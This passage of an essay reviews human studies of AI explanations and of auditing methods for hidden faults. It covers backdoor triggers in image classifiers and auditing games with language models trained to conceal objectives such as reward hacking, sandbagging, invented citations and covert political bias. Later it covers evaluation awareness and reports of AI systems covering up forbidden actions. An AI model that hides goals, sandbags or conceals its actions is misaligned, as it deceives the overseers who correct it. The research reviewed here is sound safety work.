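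Comparing an explanation with a simple alternative can also change how good it looks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the generated images that Olah's team had used to show what parts of GoogLeNet respond to. Participants saw images for one channel, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the first experiment, 10 people were right 82 percent of the time with the generated images, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs that activated the channel instead, they were right 92 percent of the time, and they were faster and more confident. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and specialists in this kind of network did no better than the other participants.

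Generated images therefore give people useful information, though less than photographs chosen by a simple search. The test was also easy, because the researchers deliberately used photographs from near the extremes of activation. People would probably have done worse with a photograph that activated the channel moderately. Even with these easy pairs, people were right only 65 percent of the time when shown a single generated image, which is what many publications show, compared with 73 percent for a single photograph.

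### Wrong mental models and how to correct them

Users' own expectations of a system compete with any explanation they are given. Charles River Analytics, which led the CAMEL project, recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers had made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks by giving it rules such as "if an enemy is in the bottom left and you have an odd number of soldiers, stop shooting". A participant who discovered the rule could take control at the right moment or lure the enemy out of that corner.

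*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that many participants formed "impressively wrong" ideas about the AI helper and kept them. Some saw a few failures and dismissed it as terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail for that reason. Many treated the helper as a person who was scared of big enemies or felt overwhelmed. One said it sought out the biggest opponent and needed to be bailed out, when it was actually attacking whatever was nearest.

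The researchers had made a similar mistake before. One of their earlier agents played the maze game Amidar well and seemed to dodge its enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment. They tried to explain these moves but could not get sensible answers. When they removed the enemies or moved the player, the agent's score fell sharply. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no dodging strategy for them to explain.

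Explanations did help in the StarCraft game. After working with CAMEL, participants understood the helper's strengths and weaknesses better and scored higher when playing with the helper. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. This is good evidence that people can learn when to rely on a system, though Druce and colleagues leave the sample size and full results to another publication. Teaching the participants also took a lot of work. An experimenter led each one through a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and interpret them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The rules behind the failures were simple enough to state in a sentence, which is unlikely to be true of most faults in a trained network.

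The Oregon State team reached similar conclusions about guidance. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the war-game agent because the agent had no coherent model of its world. They built a new agent for a StarCraft II game that predicts future states and searches through them, and displayed part of its search as a tree. In a comparison of 22 people, those who saw the tree made 48 remarks that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from those who saw only the immediate options. The count is a weak measure because a tree gives people more to remark on. The team also noticed that participants had to invent their own method of studying the agent as they went.

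After-action review for AI (AAR/AI) adapts a method that US Army soldiers use to review their training. A person says what ought to happen next, watches what the agent does, explains why it did that, and writes down what they have learned. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this method on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They all saw the same explanations of the same 10 bugs, some of which the researchers had exaggerated to make them noticeable. In one bug, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two new units of a kind that could be built only one at a time.

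| | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 10 bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real bug | 18% | 12% |

The review nearly tripled the share of bugs that people found. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, said in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) that good tools are "only part of the story". Even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the bugs, and most of what they reported was not a bug. They also had to finish each part of the explanation before moving on, so some of the benefit may come from looking longer. Both groups had explanations, so the experiment shows that the review helps people use explanations, but not that the explanations were better than none.

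Trained developers may do better. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) found that two thirds of the practitioners they studied could use several kinds of explanation to identify bugs in computer-vision models. But the practitioners followed no standard procedure, and the researchers, too, called for interfaces that guide the user.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Most users of an AI system are trying to decide whether to take its recommendation, not to find bugs. Many experiments had found that explanations make people more accurate at this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in the evidence. In all eight such experiments they examined, the system would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent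 of the time, people with the system 75 percent, and the system alone 87 percent. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues, who included Ribeiro, one of the creators of LIME, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either as highlighted words or as a written argument. The beer reviews gave these results:

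| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| The system alone | 84% |
| People who saw the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer | 88% |

People and the system together did better than either alone, but showing an explanation as well as the confidence figure did not improve the result further. The same was true of the other two tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5 percent more accurate when the system was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and participants learned to be wary of it.

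People's opinions of the system's help did not match its effect on their accuracy. On the logic questions, 63 percent found the system useful when it showed arguments written by experts, compared with 45 percent when it showed only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The version with expert arguments showed them for one answer when the system's confidence was high and for two answers when it was low. This made people less inclined to follow the system when its confidence was low, but they still had to find the right answer themselves.

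This may happen because explanations leave too much out, which would be a reason to follow Rudin and replace the opaque model with one that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum, adding, for example, 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the resulting price. The model used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but every participant could see all eight, and both versions predicted the same prices for the apartments that the researchers compared. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

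In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. They also said they were a quarter of a point more confident in it, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-fact model. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. Both models valued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too highly, because neither accounted for the unusual combination. Most worryingly, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The finding held in a repeat experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

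In another experiment, 1,000 people guessed each price before they saw the model, which let the researchers measure how far the model moved them:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first guess, u₂ the final one and m the model's price. Someone who moves from 1.0 to 1.2 million dollars after seeing a price of 1.4 million has a weight of 0.5. The simple visible model moved people no more than the complicated hidden one. However, participants who saw the weights were now better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments. Having made a guess of their own, they may have been more likely to notice the three bathrooms. In the last experiment, the researchers added a message that pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

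Too much information is therefore the most likely cause, as it was for the Oregon State participants who saw both bars and maps. The result shows that a faithful and simple explanation can make an ordinary user worse at catching a mistake. It does not refute Rudin, whose main concern was that people should be able to inspect and contest a model. A regulator with a week to study the weights could easily spot the problem with bathrooms.

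These results are hard to reconcile with Turek's lesson that explanations help more when the system is wrong. The difference probably comes from what the explanations were about. CAMEL's users studied replays in advance to learn under what conditions the helper failed, then decided when to use it. Bansal and colleagues' participants received reasons for one recommendation while they were deciding, and a wrong answer is more persuasive with reasons attached. The experiments also differed in task and training, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

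Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the more pessimistic view of explanations attached to advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. Some participants saw AI suggestions, which were sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than people who had no AI help, whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasoning or highlighting. With a bare label, tutors got 66 percent of these questions wrong and online participants 76 percent. With written reasoning alone, tutors and online participants did not differ significantly, so expertise offered no clear protection against a bad argument.

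*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that explains much of this pattern by proposing that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefits. They will check advice if the explanation makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. If a program solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting words in a beer review makes checking harder, because a reader who wants to know whether the program missed something has to read the words it did not highlight. Researchers have also begun to separate reliance from trust. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) measured how far participants chose to use the AI system's predictions separately from how much they trusted the system.

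### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most new methods probably never go through experiments like these. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the total, had tested an explanation on people. Suh told the laboratory that they had expected 30 or 40 percent.

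The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7 percent, because the search would miss papers that describe an experiment with people only in the main text, or whose abstracts say "participants" instead of "user". Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had undercounted by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7 percent. An earlier survey that they cite covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that only about one in five had tested explanations with users, which is probably a better estimate for prominent work.

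The tests researchers do run are often poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Others only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between its explanation and an obviously worse one with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

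## Whether the methods uncover hidden faults

Even with a structured review, people studying a StarCraft agent found fewer than a quarter of its ten known bugs. Safety researchers care more about finding hidden faults than about predicting an agent's next move, because a dangerous system might pass every test its developers thought of running. Explanations have exposed some faults, but how much this proves depends on what people already suspected and whether the fault showed up in ordinary data.

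### Faults that the earlier methods exposed

In the best-known example, a staged experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students answered a set of questions, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

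| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped a lot, but 12 students had thought of snow before seeing them, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used a fault that they had not planted. A standard collection of online discussions contains headers and authors' names that reveal whether a post comes from a group about Christianity or atheism. A classifier trained on the raw posts scored 94.0 percent on the standard test, and one trained on cleaned posts scored 88.6 percent. But on web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3 percent and the second 69.0 percent. Anyone who relied on the standard test would have picked the wrong classifier, whereas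 people recruited online mostly picked the right one after reading explanations of a few predictions. Their task was easier than an auditor's, because they were comparing two classifiers and could see which one relied on names.

The horse classifier is better evidence, because nobody had planted the fault or was looking for it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner, compared two classifiers trained on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for a deep neural network, but the lower left corner for an older kind of classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source. Cutting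 out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Atrey and colleagues later recommended this practice of testing by experiment what a map suggests.

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a map for every picture in a class, groups similar maps and lets a person inspect each group. For the older classifier's horse pictures it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding. The researchers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and where the edge was sky,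 the padding was blue. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

DARPA's explainable AI programme worked with TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, to produce a tool for finding backdoors in image classifiers. The tool alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. In a poisoned classifier, the alterations often include a dense patch of colour that resembles the trigger. The user cuts out the patch, pastes it onto other pictures and checks whether the classifier changes its answers for those too.

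*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes a test with 15 people who knew some machine learning but were not familiar with backdoors. The five who used the tool were right about whether a classifier was poisoned 89 percent of the time. Five others used a version without a step that makes the alterations less noisy, and scored 68 percent. The last five had saliency maps of clean pictures and scored 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated systems alone. But the groups were tiny, the classifiers came from TrojAI's simplest set, and the participants knew they were looking for a backdoor. TrojAI also planted harder backdoors. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a single model could contain up to four triggers,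 each of which worked only on pictures of one class.

### Why an unsuspected fault is harder to find

Suppose an auditor looks at the heat maps for n pictures, and a share p of all such pictures contains the cue that sets off the fault. The chance that the auditor sees the cue at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, so a sample of 20 would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one tagged picture. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one picture in a million, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, the auditor would still have to notice that one map among 10,000 looked odd.

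Someone who suspects that a model relies on a cue can test this by adding the cue to pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the model did not assign to class j, then measured the share that the model now assigned to j. They called a model faulty if the share was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The test needs no explanation of the model, but it does require a guess about the cue.

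They trained models to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to assess arthritis from X-rays of knees and to recognise dog breeds. In the faulty models, one class went with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of image similarity, on which identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

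| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when a model relies on it. But they also highlight it fairly strongly when the model does not use it, so a user who checks the maps for the tag may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation looks best in the first row and worst in the other two, which fits its failure in the randomization tests.

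The last row represents a user who has never seen a tagged X-ray. With guided backpropagation, the faulty model's maps look much like the sound model's. With the other two methods, the two models' maps differ more, but a user seldom has a sound version of the model for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that is missing from the picture. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

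Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers. "Concept scores" measure how much a model depends on concepts a person chose in advance, such as stripes.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
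|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people hesitate over the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. Those who saw influential training pictures hesitated just as much over the sound model. Only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, and someone must name a concept before it can be scored. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations when the cue is unknown and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

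### Searching for the trigger

Methods that generate their own pictures can search for a backdoor's trigger without being given a picture that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such methods help people find backdoors in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors in one image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face that made the classifier label any picture "bullfrog". Four responded to a style, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four to an ordinary object, such as a fork, which often made the classifier label a photograph "cicada". The classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

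Casper and colleagues first ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch, an advantage that an auditor would not have. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. They then tried nine methods that generate or search for images linked to the class that the backdoor produces. A thousand people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

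No method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. The technique from *Feature Visualization* did not convincingly succeed, though a variant that draws the image with a small network did better. Pictures for hidden units were less useful than those for the output unit, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through several units together. The most helpful methods search for a patch that makes the classifier give the chosen answer on many different pictures, much like the DARPA tool.

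This result is better than attribution's, but the experiment was easier than a real audit. The researchers knew which class each backdoor produced and targeted the methods at that class, and the participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted backdoors unusually strongly, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

### The same test for reverse engineering

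Since before 2019, Olah's team had practised finding faults that colleagues had planted in vision networks. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised a larger auditing game with a language model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, as when the robot vacuum cleaner collected the same dirt twice. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who investigated the model without knowing the objective found it.

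That result is encouraging for auditing as a whole, but it does not show how much reverse engineering contributed. The game also introduced a method that does not require looking inside the network. The auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the model may then reveal things it has learned to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which auditors could not reliably tell models that hid their abilities from harmless ones. Measurements of the models' activations gave useful signals but also false alarms.

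Human auditors cannot play such a game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, which they could run repeatedly with different tools. They built 56 versions of a language model, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour and two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled them through either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

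| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent supplied | 51.6% |
| Activations adjusted to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote varied prompts for the three successful tools. Without those prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary conversation. The honesty adjustment hindered the agent because it led the models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

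Tools that look inside the network helped with some models. Where the training against confession was weaker and the model had learned the behaviour from documents, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With two of the tools that use only the model's text, it found the answer in 15 of 16 runs.

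Another model wrote programs that passed their tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output format of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in coming up with the right hypothesis, which is then easy to check. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with saliency maps.

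These comparisons may not hold for real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which can leave unusually readable traces in the network. This should have favoured the tools that examine the network's internals. But the agent ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable auditor might have used the clues better.

### Audits of real models

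Developers have begun to use interpretability when they evaluate their own models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence. That work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An assistant with this awareness might give honest advice only during tests. If researchers can find the activations that represent "this is a test", they can weaken them and see whether the model still behaves well.

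Anthropic went further in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the language model, V, receives a list of activations h and writes a description. Another copy, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the distance

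‖h − R(V(h))‖

so the description has to carry information about what the network represents. In the audit, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed that it was in a test but did not say so. Agents equipped with it also did better than agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to that model's training data.

This looks like a return to explanations in words, and it has some of the same risks. The Frogger commentary network learned only to sound like a person, whereas these descriptions must allow another model to rebuild the activations. But the training does not directly reward truth, so a description could contain a false detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings by independent methods. Because there is no complete list of a real model's faults, an audit can show that the tool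 finds some of them, but not how many it misses.

### The reassessment of full reverse engineering

Results like these led several leading researchers to lower their ambitions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that such attempts, such as lie detection, generally did no better than simpler methods. One simpler method is the linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations. To build one that detects lies, researchers collect the activations for many true and false statements and choose weights that separate the two groups.

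Probes work well for faults that people can already illustrate with examples. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to reveal features that nobody had thought of, so performing worse than probes at lie detection does not refute the main argument for them. Their weak results in AuditBench are stronger evidence against that argument, because the agent was not told what to look for.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose problems that matter for the safe development of AGI and where their skills give them an advantage, then measure progress on test tasks with today's models. Reverse engineering becomes one tool among many, and a researcher who can solve the problem with a probe has no reason to trace a circuit. This makes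 failure much easier to notice than when the goal was to understand everything, but researchers may neglect faults for which nobody has yet devised a task.

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with full reverse engineering, has made a similar change. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of detail. The announcement came four weeks before 2027, Anthropic's target year for reliably detecting most problems in models.

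Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their thinking internally, methods that inspect activations become more necessary, whether or not anyone can explain the whole network.

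### The reply from those still pursuing it

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual units were readable all along and that the field gave up on them too early. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition. Cammarata went back to GoogLeNet, the source of the famous unit for cats and cars, and attributes its confusing last layer to flaws in the network's design and weak tools rather than superposition. With later design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer became easy to interpret.

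Cammarata makes a similar claim for language models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of a 32-billion-parameter model, about 90 percent of units had one main function when the positive and negative sides of each unit were counted separately. If this holds up, researchers can study the original network instead of an approximate copy, which would remove one of the main objections to attribution graphs. They could also use AI agents to run the experiments, so the work would no longer depend on people reading weights by hand.

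Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *I Can See Everything* that some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. He considers it an important advance but warns that the most dramatic comparison, a rise from 1.7 to 90 percent of units, does not compare like with like. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) writes that the original purpose of the research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Researchers name a unit by looking at the texts that activate it, so the name depends on which texts they chose.

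Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of unit activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This is good evidence that most of the model's everyday work takes place in a small, readable part. But a rare backdoor would hardly change that average, just as it would hardly change the result under Goh's standard of accuracy, and its trigger would probably not appear in the texts used to name the units. A better test for hidden faults would be to give an auditor these unit descriptions for models like those in AuditBench and count how many of the planted behaviours the auditor finds.
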